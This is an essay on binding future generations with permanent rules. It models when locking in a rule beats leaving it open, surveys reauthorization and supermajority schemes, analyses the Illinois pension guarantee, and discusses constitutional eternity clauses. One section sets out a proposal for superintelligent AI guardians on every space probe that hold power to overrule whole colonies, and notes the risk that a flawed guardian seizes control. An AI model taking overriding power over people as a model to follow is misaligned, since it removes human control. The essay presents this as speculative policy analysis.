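Forethought considers trade between people with different values the most likely route to a mostly great future. Trade might even make a ban unnecessary. Someone who finds torture abhorrent could pay a galaxy's owner not to allow it, and the price might be low unless the owner cared a great deal about it. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse describes a person who would be satisfied if their own corner of the universe went well and the rest avoided anything morally repugnant, and who might hope to secure both through trade. Trade also allows exceptions that a permanent ban would prevent. For example, people who think short-lived copies are wonderful could buy permission from those who object.

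The weakness of trade is that it rewards threats. A reader in the same discussion, summarizing the obstacles Forethought sees, mentions that threats to destroy value could consume most of it. Suppose a group owns 1% of all resources and threatens to use them for torture, and the people it threatens think a galaxy of torture is a hundred times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good. To them, carrying out the threat would be as bad as losing everything in the universe. They would be willing to give up nearly all their galaxies to prevent it, even though the group might never have wanted to torture anyone.

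An enforced ban would stop the group from carrying out that threat, which may be a stronger argument for the ban than the number of people who would torture for its own sake. The group could still make threats the ban doesn't cover, such as blowing up stars, but its victims would probably give up much less to save a star than to prevent torture.

Moorhouse also warns that a future with a very low score on the scale used for these losses need not be barren. The joy and freedom in a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one would be just as real, and our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible even if all its harms disappeared. If a ban on short-lived minds did eliminate 99.9% of the best feasible value, the remainder would still be about ten times as good as the common-sense utopia that Moorhouse and MacAskill score at 0.0001.

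## A universal code enforced in every star system

A ban on torture protects people in a distant galaxy only if someone there can enforce it. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI with a short list of rules to enforce, and that the AI keep enough power to overrule everyone in the colony. Unenforced laws often lapse, but these rules would not, so it matters a great deal whether later people can change them.

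### Why the enforcer has to travel

The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people against outsiders. Forethought worries that space would have even less government than that. If somebody conquers a galaxy, the neighbours may take millions of years to hear about it and respond, and each of them would rather improve its own defences than spend resources punishing the conqueror.

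If defence is much easier than attack, most star systems could live in peace without police. Three kinds of harm would remain. Settlers might waste whole stars in a race to claim more of them. A reckless or murderous civilization might destroy everything within its reach, for instance by triggering false vacuum decay. A cruel one might cause suffering on a scale far beyond today's factory farms, and the defences that keep everyone else safe would protect it too.

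Forethought considers it statistically inevitable that some civilization will do one of these things. If each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies has a one in a billion chance of producing such a civilization, we should expect 20 of them, and the chance of having none is about 2 in a billion. This assumes that colonies go wrong independently. If they all run on the same carefully copied instructions, as Shulman thinks they could, they might all stay safe or all fail.

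For vacuum decay, most of the uncertainty is then about physics. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the laws of nature allow it, and somebody would certainly trigger it early enough to ruin nearly everything, then preventing it is worth up to 0.1% of the future's value. A code that sacrificed more than that would also have to be justified by preventing the other two harms.

### Life under the guardian

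The AI Futures Project had briefly mentioned such guardians as a way to stop colonies from seizing star systems that belong to others. In Forethought's broader proposal, a guardian would also monitor industrial growth in its system and any new superintelligence that people built there, since either could threaten its control. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board, and it would audit how people used their computers. Otherwise, people could govern themselves as they wished. Forethought would match the level of surveillance to the potential harm, so a few people might evade taxes, but nobody could build a device that might destroy the universe.

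The guardian could also enforce contracts for people who wanted it to. For example, Earl, on Earth, might agree to use some of his resources for hedonium if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running hedonium probably looks much like one running copies of Earl, so Andy could easily cheat. Even if Earl found out, he would already have kept his side of the bargain for 2 million years. A guardian at each end could check, which would allow many more trades between people with different values.

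This could raise the expected value of the future, because people might not build guardians on their own. It doesn't make L negative, though, because a civilization without the floor could still choose to build them.

Some people would lose freedom or privacy that they value for its own sake, and Forethought concedes that the future would be worth less to them. The guardians might also delay settlement. Forethought thinks it may be best to wait until people have reflected on the rules and until technology has nearly reached its limits, so that the designers know which dangers to guard against.

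The guardians might fail, and Forethought wants them to be 100% reliable. Even keeping the chance of a single failure among 10²¹ guardians below 1% would require each to have at most a 1 in 10²³ chance of failing over its whole service. Testing could not establish a rate that low, so the designers would need something closer to a mathematical proof. Forethought suggests formally verified software, backups and error correction, and says it would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code.

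If all guardians have the same design, one bug could hand every colony to a faulty AI. Using several designs reduces this danger but increases others. Suppose ten different designs each guard a tenth of the stars, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that every guardian is flawed falls from 1% to 1 in 10²⁰, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to nearly 10%. For a danger that spreads, such as vacuum decay, a single flawed design could ruin everything. For harms that stay within one colony, the expected share of colonies with a flawed guardian is 1% either way. On a linear view, using several designs therefore has no expected benefit for contained harms and makes spreading dangers worse. It would help more on a bounded view, where a tenth of the galaxies is nearly as good as all of them.

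### Changing the code and switching it off

Forethought would let legitimate authorities send the guardians new instructions. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, guardians everywhere would start to enforce it. If someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, all guardians would start watching for it. Forethought does not specify how people would make these decisions.

Because of distance, settlers in many galaxies could keep receiving new rules from Earth for a long time, but their votes would never reach Earth. Messages could reach Earth from only about 2 billion galaxies, so at most a tenth of the galaxies within reach could take part in a vote counted there. Anyone who seized the transmitter or forged its signature could rewrite the law for people who had no way to object.

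The guardians could also be temporary. Forethought suggests that they switch themselves off after people have settled every reachable star, ideally once galaxies are too far apart for anything to pass between them, so that a disaster in one couldn't spread to the others. Two galaxy groups that are now 10 million light-years apart will lose contact in about 130 billion years. If people can live equally well around the smallest stars for 10 trillion years, the guardians would operate for a little over 1% of that time.

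The 55 galaxies of the Local Group will never drift apart, so a disaster could still spread among them after the guardians switched off. Switching off would also end the protection against cruelty, as Forethought acknowledges. A ban on torture would need guardians for as long as anyone could suffer.

Forethought calls the plan "a lock-in event". If the code covers too much and is too hard to change, it may stop moral progress. If it covers too little or is too easy to change, people with bad intentions will work around it or rewrite it. Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. But it thinks its plan may involve close to the least lock-in that would avoid a catastrophe, because people would have even fewer choices under the alternatives it considers, such as filling the universe with hedonium or letting one very wise AI make every important decision.

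### What an open choice is worth

Economists have a way to value the choice that a permanent rule takes away. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied when people should develop wild land that nobody could later restore, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis of irreversible decisions. All three found that people who expect to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible than a comparison of average results would suggest, even if they don't mind risk.

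Let K be the value of keeping a rule and D the value of dropping it. If people have to decide now, the best they can do is choose whichever has the higher expected value. If they can wait until they know the truth, they will get the higher of the two in every case. The difference is the option value:

option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

Suppose people are 90% sure that a rule is right. A future scores 1 if it keeps a right rule or drops a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Fixing the rule forever has an expected score of 0.9. If people leave it open, and their descendants learn the truth and act on it, the score is 1, so the option value of leaving it open is 0.1.

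The option value can never be negative as long as later people want the same things as we do. But their values may have worsened. Let d be the chance that they break the rule whatever the evidence shows, because they want what it forbids. They will then do the right thing only by accident, with a probability of 0.1, and the expected score of leaving the rule open is

(1 − d) × 1 + d × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9d

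Binding is better if 0.9 is greater than this, which happens when d is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. Let p be the chance that the rule is right, a the loss from keeping a wrong rule, and b the loss from dropping a right one. A permanent rule has an expected loss of (1 − p)a and an open one has an expected loss of dpb, so binding is better when

d > (1 − p)a / pb

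The table shows how likely a change for the worse has to be before people should bind their descendants.

| Chance that the rule is right | Mistakes equally bad | Dropping a right rule is 10 times worse | Keeping a wrong rule is 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | 10% | never |
| 90% | 11% | 1.1% | never |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |

A ban on agony inflicted for fun probably belongs in the bottom row of the third column, where even a 1 in 1,000 chance of worse descendants is enough to justify it. A ban on short-lived digital copies might belong in the top row of the last column, because nobody knows whether it is right and a mistake could lose most of the future's potential value. People who want a universal code can therefore consistently support the first ban and oppose the second.

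The threshold also falls if later people learn less. Suppose they have only an even chance of discovering the truth and otherwise keep the rule. If the rule has a 90% chance of being right and the mistakes are equally bad, binding is better when d is above about 6%.

If values have a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of going wrong for good, the total chance passes 11% after about 12,000 years. Learning may take much less time, since MacAskill notes that superintelligent AIs might get through a long reflection quickly. It is therefore sensible to leave the rules open while people are learning fast, and then fix only the ones they have become sure about. Forethought similarly recommends that any final version of the code come after careful reflection.

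The example omits that doing nothing can also be irreversible. Once probes have left without guardians, nobody can catch up with them to install any. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore also counts against launching too early. Staying at home for a while, which loses three or four galaxies a year, or launching with guardians that accept new instructions would keep the most options open.

### When later people are worse

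*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes a related argument about human extinction. Someone unsure whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, because people could choose extinction later but couldn't reverse it. According to the essay, people in the worst futures would have neither the power nor the wish to make that choice, because a world whose people could reflect calmly and agree to do the right thing wouldn't be so bad.

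Brauner and Grosse-Holz had made a similar point in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, warning that humane values might have little control over the future. The forum essay quotes their argument that most of the expected harm would come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. The researcher Lukas Gloor adds that if careful, modest altruists end up in charge, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures, so leaving the choice to them helps only where it is needed least.

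The essay does not show that keeping options open never works, either in general or for a universal code. It weighs an open future against extinction, whereas a code would leave people alive and free to do most things. The reason for d in the model still applies to a code, though. If bad descendants do most of the damage, then b, the loss from dropping a right rule, may be far larger if they drop it than if we do.

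But a permanent rule helps against bad descendants only if it holds against them. Let m be the chance that people with worse values manage to break a supposedly permanent rule, while well-meaning people go on obeying it even if it is wrong. With the original numbers, binding is then better than leaving the rule open if

d > 0.1 / (0.9 − 0.8m)

If the rule always holds, the threshold is 11%, as before. If bad rulers break it half the time, the threshold rises to 20%, and if they break it three quarters of the time, to 33%. If they always break it, the rule restrains only the people who need it least. Bad rulers would probably break ordinary laws nearly always and rules enforced by a working guardian almost never, so the case for permanent rules is much better if Forethought's machinery works than if it doesn't.

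A guardian could also be faulty and ruin the colony. If a rule protects only 1% of the colony's value, a 1% chance of this cancels the whole benefit.

The people who write the code might also be the bad ones. Another reader of the forum essay argued that even calm, reflective humans might choose terrible things, such as savage punishments for outsiders, or free will at the price of enormous suffering. This reader would trust the option most if they alone held it, but humanity is a very different agent. For the same reason, we should be less sure of any rule that today's governments would agree on, which lowers p. In the second column of the table, lowering p from 99% to 90% raises the threshold from 1% to 11%.

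### Telling drift from learning

The model assumes that we can tell whether later people have learned something or become worse. In practice, the two might look the same to us. Someone in 1700 might have seen our laws on religion or marriage, which most of us consider progress, as corruption.

A discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A* considered one proposed solution, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI does what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A common objection is that a version of yourself who has thought for a thousand years might be so alien that you wouldn't accept its wishes as your own. One participant suggested asking instead what that future self would do if it were trying to help the present one, and acting only where many simulated futures agreed. Applied to a universal code, this would let later people overturn a rule only for reasons that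 the code's makers could come to accept. That would protect the code from corruption, but it would also block any real moral discovery that its makers were incapable of accepting.

In the same discussion, a participant suggested a universal ban on permanent commitments by anyone who isn't at least somewhat aware of what they are giving up. The concern was that AI assistants that keep believers faithful forever might spread as people copied one another to prove their devotion. A guardian that enforced the ban would itself be a permanent commitment, so its makers should presumably have to meet the same condition.

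Given this uncertainty, MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, proposes aiming for viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. More precisely, its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. He compares this approach to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where they should go. Utopians instead choose the destination in advance, and their record is bad. People who only solve the most urgent problem have no way to decide between, say, curing diseases sooner and slowing down to become wiser.

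Viatopia would include material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid wars and to trade, and a wide range of futures still open. But MacAskill also wants it to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. Keeping the future open therefore also requires a floor of guarantees, at least for the institutions people use to debate and decide.

Such a floor could easily be worthwhile. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, the present outlook is worth 8% of the best feasible future, while viatopia is worth at least 50%. If a floor reduced the value of every future by 1%, it would make up for that loss by raising the chance of reaching viatopia by about 0.2 percentage points.

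His readers doubted that people could identify the right structures. David Mathers asked why we should be better at describing viatopia than we have been at utopia, and noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. The researcher Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree about which arguments are good, and that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values usefully. He expects AI to make this worse, or not improve it enough, unless someone finds a way of doing philosophy that convinces everyone. If he is right, later people will learn less than the simple model assumes, so leaving choices to them is worth less.

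A third reader thought that competitive markets, together with taxes on harmful activities, might be all the structure people need. Ord replied that economic theory shows only that such markets reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, which could leave one person extremely rich and 8 billion people miserable. A good result might also require redistributing wealth on a huge scale.

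Leaving a choice open also doesn't mean it will stay open. MacAskill and Assadi distinguish lock-in, where some distribution of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent, from persistent path dependence, where early events continue to affect the outcome without fixing it completely. If either is likely soon, people who refuse to adopt a permanent code may get somebody else's. In the model, this has the same effect as a higher d, because people who don't follow the evidence end up controlling the rule.

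### The gains from tying one's own hands

A permanent rule can protect against later people being worse, but it can also be useful to people whose values never change. Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by making it impossible for themselves to back down, because the other side then has to adjust. Jon Elster wrote about Ulysses, who expected the Sirens to tempt him for a while and had his sailors tie him to the mast beforehand so that he could hear them without steering towards them.

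A universal code could bring both kinds of gain. If everyone knows that a guardian will stop theft and racing, nobody gains by preparing for either. If a group can't torture anyone, it can't extort galaxies by threatening torture. Suppose these benefits are worth 0.05 on the scale of the two-period example. Binding is then better than leaving the rule open if d is above 5.6%, half the earlier threshold. If the benefits are worth 0.1 or more, binding is better even if everyone's values are certain to stay the same.

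These gains depend on other people believing the promise. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests that China might let the United States lead the development of superintelligence if the Americans could credibly promise to share power and benefits. He thinks this would be in the American interest too, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. That is true if each extra slice matters less than the one before. On a linear view, where every slice matters equally, the two are worth the same, so someone with that view would accept the deal only if it also made the pie larger or a catastrophe less likely.

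Elster came to doubt that constitutions resemble Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, because the people who write them mostly bind others. The founders of a universal code would bind settlers who didn't yet exist, in galaxies the founders would never see. Those settlers would receive some of the benefits, such as safety from vacuum decay, but none of the bargaining gains that persuaded the founders to sign.

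### Codes that people can still revise

Most practical proposals fall somewhere between a permanent rule and no rule. In the two-period example, what matters is who finds a revision procedure easier to use. Let g be the chance that well-meaning people manage to drop a wrong rule, and m, as before, the chance that people with worse values manage to drop it. A revisable rule beats a permanent one if

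g / m > 8d / (1 − d)

If there is a 10% chance that values get worse, the procedure is worth having even if both groups find it about equally easy. At 20%, it has to be twice as easy for the well-meaning group, and at 50%, it has to be eight times as easy.

**Reauthorization.** MacAskill wants new global laws and institutions to expire unless renewed, for instance after 20 years. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought reports that the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the American-led project. A less binding agreement can therefore sometimes attract more partners, the opposite of Schelling's effect.

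If a good rule must be renewed, bad actors can end it by blocking renewal instead of repealing it, or threaten to block renewal until the others give them something. The risk also builds up over time. A rule that comes up for renewal every 20 years will face 50,000 votes in a million years. If each vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the rule has less than a 1% chance of surviving them all. That would be a disaster for a ban on destroying the universe, since a single lapse might be enough for someone to destroy it. Doubling the interval after each renewal would reduce the number of votes to 15 and the total risk to about 0.15%, if the risk per vote stayed the same. But a mistake in the rule that survived the early votes could then last for hundreds of thousands of years.

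Intelsat's members avoided a lapse because the interim terms stayed in force during the negotiations. Keeping interim terms in force allows a different abuse, since anyone who does well under them can drag out the talks.

The right interval is also unclear. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He used mortality tables to estimate that about half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead by then. If people had a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying each year, the same method would give 970 years. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience 20 years as 20,000.

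For this reason, *How to make the future better* suggests that a law could instead expire after people had done a certain amount of computation. If the limit were 20 years' worth at the present rate, and computing power quadrupled every year, the law would expire in under two and a half years. Anyone who wanted it gone sooner could use up the allowance by running pointless calculations, which would be easiest for whoever owned the most computing power.

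Under **supermajority revision**, a rule stays in force until, say, two thirds of voters agree to change it. This makes it harder for a bad faction to drop a good rule, but it also lets a third of voters protect a bad one, perhaps because they profit from it. A faction of digital minds could also get around the requirement by copying itself. A group with 10% of the votes would need to multiply its numbers by 18 to reach two thirds, which takes just over four doublings. Raising the requirement to 90% would add only about two more. A supermajority requirement therefore gives little protection unless the code also stops people from manufacturing voters, such as by making copies share one vote, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for human clones.

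Elon Musk has suggested making laws easy to repeal in a settlement on Mars, according to Universe Today's *What Will Politics Look Like on Other Planets?*. Passing a law would take 60% of the voters, more than 40% could remove it at any time, and every law would have an expiry date. These rules would be a good way to get rid of useless regulations, but they would barely protect a floor, because 41% of the voters could take away the other 59%'s guaranteed share or their protection from slavery.

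A rule can also have a sunset clause, which ends it for good when some condition is met, as Forethought suggests for the guardians. The people the rule restrains can then prepare for its end, while those who benefit from it can try to prevent the condition from being met. If guardians switch off only after settlers have reached every star, anyone who gains from their presence could keep one star empty. The guardians would also have to switch themselves off, since by design nobody else in the colony could force them to.

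People can also agree now on limits that take effect only later. *How to make the future better* mentions rules on space resources that would start once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Governments may sign such rules more readily while nobody knows who will be restricted. But a company could evade them by booking its space profits on Earth, keeping its reported activity in space just below the threshold. By the time others corrected the figures, the company might be too powerful to restrain.

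None of these clauses helps if people can't undo a rule's effects. A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* made this point about its proposal that companies publish all their AI research. The reader thought uncertainty about the right policy was a reason to prefer plans that people can amend. Governments could repeal the publication requirement after a year, but everyone would still know what the companies had published.

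## The Illinois pension guarantee

Lawmakers have often tried to bind their successors, though on a smaller scale than a rule enforced across galaxies. Article XIII, section 5 of the Illinois constitution, adopted in 1970, makes membership in a public pension system "an enforceable contractual relationship" whose benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired". The guarantee covered a limited group, public employees, and gave them only what the state had already offered. By June 2025, the state's pension funds were $143.5 billion short of what they needed, and the state was spending almost a fifth of its main budget on pensions.

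### What the clause protects

Before 1970, most public pensions in Illinois were legally gifts. According to Aaron Maduff, a lawyer who later represented pension members in court, the law didn't treat workers' payments into the system as their side of a bargain because they had to pay to keep their jobs. In 1969, the five systems that the state pays into were also badly underfunded, with about 41.8% of the money they needed.

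The delegate who introduced the clause at the constitutional convention said that it copied wording New York had adopted in 1938, and that New York had fully funded its pensions since then. He hoped that if legislators couldn't cut pensions, they would have to pay for them. But the drafters didn't require legislators to fund pensions. The Illinois Supreme Court, in *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015), explains that the clause protects the benefits and leaves politicians to work out how to finance them.

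The courts have ruled that the protection starts on a worker's first day, not at retirement, so the state can't reduce the pension benefits its current employees will earn in later years. If legislators improve pensions, the improvement also becomes permanent for everyone who keeps working under it. They can therefore lower pensions only for people the state hasn't hired yet, as they did in 2010 for anyone joining from 2011.

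### Three percent a year

Employees who joined before 2011 get an automatic 3% increase every year once they have been retired for a full year. The increases compound, according to Justia's *Jones v. Mun. Employees' Annuity & Benefit Fund*, a summary of a 2016 case about Chicago's pensions. A pension that starts at P is therefore worth

P × 1.03ᵗ

after t increases. In the court's example, a worker with 30 years of service and final pay of $1,800 a month retires on $901.80 a month. After 30 increases, the pension is 2.43 times as large, or about $2,190. If the increases didn't compound, it would be about $1,710.

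The 3% annual increase doesn't depend on inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the pension buys 34% more after 30 years than it did at the start, at the state's expense. Social Security increases, which do follow prices, averaged 3.98% a year between 1975 and 2014. If prices rose that fast for 30 years, the pensioner would lose 25% of the pension's buying power.

The increases also raise the amount the state has to save. If its investments return 7% a year, as the teachers' fund assumes, a 30-year pension that rises by 3% a year requires 37% more money at the start than a level one. That is a large addition, but legislators could have calculated it in advance.

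### The 2013 law

By 2013, the five systems held 41.1% of what they needed, almost the same as in 1969, and rating agencies had downgraded the state's credit. In December, the legislature passed a law that cut pensions for members of four of the systems who had joined before 2011. It made members under 46 wait up to five years longer to retire and capped the salary that counted towards a pension. It replaced the flat 3% yearly increase with a more limited formula, cancelled between one and five of the increases, and changed an interest rate that some teachers and university staff could use to calculate their pensions. One sponsor said the law would reduce the shortfall by $21.4 billion, or about 22%.

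Pension members sued, and in May 2015 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck down the whole law. The state had all but conceded that the cuts violated the clause, but argued that a government always keeps some power to override its contracts when the public good requires it.

The court had rejected a similar argument during the Great Depression, when Chicago claimed that paying its judges the full salaries the constitution protected would cripple its work against crime, fire and disease. The court made the city pay. In 2015, the judges added that recessions are predictable and that the legislature was largely responsible for its own crisis. The legislature also had milder remedies, such as a new repayment schedule or higher taxes. Legislators had let a temporary income tax increase lapse while they were still debating pensions, and the law's chief sponsor had admitted in the Senate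 that there were alternatives.

Within a year, the court had also unanimously struck down a similar law for Chicago, according to the *Illinois Public Employee Relations Report*.

### What the state owes now

*Special Pension Briefing* (Bae, Fast and colleagues, 2025), written for the legislature's forecasting commission, gives the latest official figures. On June 30, 2025, the five systems needed $274.9 billion to cover the benefits people had already earned, and had assets worth $131.5 billion, or 47.8% of that. The shortfall was $143.5 billion, or $144.6 billion if investment gains and losses are spread over five years. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) puts public pensions nationally at 85% funded, though it may calculate the figure differently.

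In the fiscal year ending in June 2027, the state is due to pay the pension systems $11.9 billion, including $10.8 billion from its general funds. According to CBS News' *Illinois' projected $927M surplus could give way to $2.4B deficit next*, the governor's budget office expects the state to spend roughly $56 billion this year, so the general funds payment equals about 19% of that spending.

Only $2.6 billion of the $11.9 billion pays for pensions that employees earn this year, and the rest goes towards the debt. The systems' own actuaries calculate that they need $17.0 billion, which is $5.1 billion more. If the state took that $5.1 billion from its general funds, pensions would use about 28% of those funds. The official actuary also found in the 2025 review that the legal formula for these payments "does not adequately fund the systems" (Illinois Auditor General, *2025 State Actuary Report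 Digest*, 2025).

Under current law, the actuaries expect the shortfall to peak at $146.1 billion in 2026 and then fall until the systems hold 90% of what they need in 2045. By then, the state would be paying $18.6 billion a year.

### How much of the debt the clause caused

Bae and colleagues break down the $125.9 billion increase in the shortfall since fiscal year 1996, when the current payment schedule took effect.

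| Cause | Change in shortfall | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The state paid in too little | +$59.5 billion | 47% |
| Actuaries changed their assumptions, for instance about investment returns | +$34.2 billion | 27% |
| Demographic and other factors | +$19.6 billion | 16% |
| Investments returned less than expected | +$9.9 billion | 8% |
| Legislators raised benefits | +$5.8 billion | 5% |
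| Buyouts and smaller pay rises than expected | −$3.0 billion | −2% |

The 5% understates the guarantee's role because it counts only benefit increases adopted since 1996 and leaves out pensions that the state had promised earlier. Whether the state paid "too little" also depends on how much it had promised, since the same payments would have covered a larger share of smaller pensions. The figures show that the state didn't pay for its promise, but they don't show that it could have afforded to.

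The Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund, for local government employees, is subject to the same clause as the state systems, according to Equable Institute's *Legal Environment for Pension Policies* (2026). The state doesn't finance it, and at the end of 2013 it held 96.7% of the assets it needed. Its benefits aren't identical to those of the state systems, but a guarantee that nobody could cut didn't prevent it from saving nearly enough.

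A state can quickly get into trouble by underpaying its pension plan, as Kentucky did. WKU Public Radio's *Once worst-funded in the country, Kentucky public pension plan improves again* (2026) reports that the main plan for state employees had more than it needed in 2002, when politicians began to pay only part of what actuaries recommended. By 2018, after a market crash and more than a decade of low payments, the plan held 12.9% of what it needed. The state has since paid the full recommended amount and more, and the plan has recovered to 32.6%.

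The pension clause blocked a law that would have reduced the shortfall by $21.4 billion, an amount equal to 15% of today's shortfall. If that sum had grown at 7% a year, the return that the teachers' fund expects on its investments, it would have reached about $48 billion by 2025, or a third of the shortfall. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because the state would have paid in less each year if it had owed less. Without the clause, legislators might have cut pensions further, but most of the debt would probably still exist.

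The clause may also have made underpayment easier. Pensioners whose benefits are safe lose nothing when the state skips a payment into the pension fund, so they have less reason to protest. This is hard to test because the state had started underpaying long before the clause existed. In 1917, a report commissioned by the legislature described the condition of Illinois's public pensions as "one of insolvency".

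Retirees get the money and use it, so the debt also isn't the same as lost value. If a dollar spent on pensions does 90% as much good as it would in the best alternative use, the state gives up 1.9% of what its budget could achieve.

Much of the burden falls on people the clause doesn't protect. Employees who joined after 2010 get much smaller pensions, which may not meet a federal rule that they at least match Social Security. Courts could then force the state to make up the difference, according to Shaw Local's *Pritzker sticking to proposal to fully fund pensions* (2026).

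### Changing the guarantee in Arizona and Illinois

Arizona's constitution also says that public pension benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired". In 2014, its Supreme Court rejected a cut to a retired judge's pension increases, reasoning that the protected benefit includes the formula for calculating it. Illinois's judges cited the decision a year later.

But Arizona voters then amended the state constitution in May 2016. Proposition 124 kept the guarantee, with an exception for the pension plan of police officers and firefighters. Their increases now follow consumer prices, up to 2% a year. Over 30 years, that multiplies a pension by at most 1.81, compared with 2.43 in Illinois. The main unions of the affected workers supported the change.

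Illinois can also reduce pensions if the members agree, because the clause bars only unilateral cuts. Since 2018, it has offered to buy out part of employees' pensions when they retire, and the legislature extended the programme again this year (Reed, 2026, *Extension of pension buyout program to drop $144B liability*). By June 2025, the buyouts had reduced the shortfall by $1.5 billion, or about 1%. People tend to accept such offers only when they expect to gain, so the state can't save much this way.

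Illinois hasn't come close to amending the clause. The nearest attempt was a 2012 ballot question that would have required a three-fifths vote to raise public pensions. It fell short of the 60% of votes it needed, even though it would have left existing benefits alone. The Illinois Policy Institute, a free-market advocacy group, still campaigns for an amendment. Its *Illinois lawmakers plan to short pensions by $5.1B in July* proposes following the amendment with reforms loosely based on the 2013 law.

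The two amendments before the Illinois House in April 2026 concerned a tax on millionaires and the drawing of legislative districts, not pensions, according to NPR Illinois' *Big ideas dominate key legislative stretch* (2026). CBS News' *Illinois millionaire tax amendment fails to gain enough support from House* explains that an amendment needs 71 votes in the House before it can go to the voters, and that the next deadline is in May 2028. Governor JB Pritzker wants to keep the benefits and pay off the debt, so that the pension systems are fully funded by 2048.

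A second constitutional rule makes that harder, because it requires Illinois to tax all income at the same rate. When Pritzker asked voters in 2020 to allow higher rates on higher incomes, only 46% agreed, according to the Daily Herald's *Despite mounting budget pressure, graduated income tax remains political long shot* (2026). The failed millionaire tax would have raised between $2.1 billion and $3.8 billion a year, depending on the estimate, which is less than the $5.1 billion the state underpays. Its sponsors wanted to spend the money on schools and property tax relief.

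Amending the pension clause might still leave the state owing most of its pension debt. The United States Constitution also forbids states to impair contracts, and the Illinois judges wrote that the 2013 law would have violated that ban too. An amendment that affected only benefits not yet earned would mainly reduce the $2.6 billion annual cost of new benefits.

### From pensions to permanent floors

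A promise that grows at a fixed rate can outgrow the resources that pay for it. If the promise takes a share s of the resources today and grows by i a year while they grow by g, its share after t years is

s × ((1 + i) / (1 + g))ᵗ

With i at 3% and g at 2%, the share rises by a third in 30 years and 17,000-fold in 1,000 years. A promise that began at one ten-thousandth of the economy would exceed the whole economy after about 940 years.

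Illinois never faces this problem in full, because every pension ends when the pensioner and any surviving dependants die. A permanent floor for people who live extremely long lives would have no such limit. If the worker in the court's example lived for 1,000 years after retiring, the pension would reach about $74 quadrillion a year, more than 700 times a world economy of $100 trillion.

The same arithmetic applies to guaranteed resources in space. If everyone alive had a claim to one star that grew by 3% a year, and nobody else ever got a claim, the claims would cover every star within reach after 860 to 1,020 years, long before ships could get to more than a tiny fraction of them. Even a claim to one megawatt each, growing at the same rate, would equal all the starlight within reach after about 2,400 years. A guarantee of a fixed amount or a fixed share would not grow to take up everything.

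Illinois's slow growth is a poor guide to an economy with advanced AI, where a decade of much faster growth could make a guarantee that seems ruinous today trivial. The state's pension shortfall is just over 18% of its yearly output, according to the Illinois Policy Institute's *Illinois’ economic future pressured by worst pension crisis in nation*. If the state paid nothing towards the shortfall for ten years and it grew by 7% a year, it would reach about 24% of output in an economy growing by 4% a year, but fall to about 2.6% in one growing by 30%.

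But that growth would end once people were using all the energy within reach, whereas a 3% increase in a permanent rule would continue. The Illinois rule that every improvement becomes permanent would then be especially risky, because people are most likely to raise a guarantee during a boom. It would be safer to let later increases expire or to tie the guarantee to the resources that exist.

The size of the original promise matters too. The five systems need $274.9 billion for benefits already earned, about five times the state's annual general funds spending. Guaranteeing a star to every person alive would take at most 8 trillionths of the reachable stars. If those claims didn't grow, future governments could mismanage almost everything else and still honour them.

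Illinois guaranteed pension payments but not the funding for them. Chicago paid its pension funds 1 or 1.25 times what its employees contributed, according to a ruling published by the Illinois Courts, even though the pensions rose by 3% a year. A floor that transferred particular stars to their owners, or to a trustee, at the start would leave no yearly payment for a government to skip. If the floor instead promised each person a megawatt from future taxes, governments could put off saving for it as Illinois did, and the people who had to cover the shortfall might not have been born when the promise was made.

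## Unamendable clauses in national constitutions

Arizona's voters could amend their pension guarantee because nothing in the state constitution prohibited it. Some national constitutions contain rules that no majority, however large, may change. Lawyers call these unamendable or eternity clauses, and they are the closest thing in existing law to a permanent floor.

The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai collected 742 national constitutions from 1789 to 2015. Fewer than a fifth of those written before 1945 had an unamendable clause, compared with more than half of those written since 1989. The clauses have also become longer and more complicated. In India, Colombia and several other countries, judges have ruled that some basic principles are unamendable even though the constitution doesn't say so.

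### Equal votes in the United States Senate

Every American state elects two senators. Under Article V of the Constitution, which sets out how to amend it, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate unless it agrees. Delegates from small states had insisted on equal votes at the convention of 1787. In *Sizing Up the Senate*, Lee and Oppenheimer (1999) describe equal representation as the outcome of a clash between interests at the time, not the application of a principle such as minority rights.

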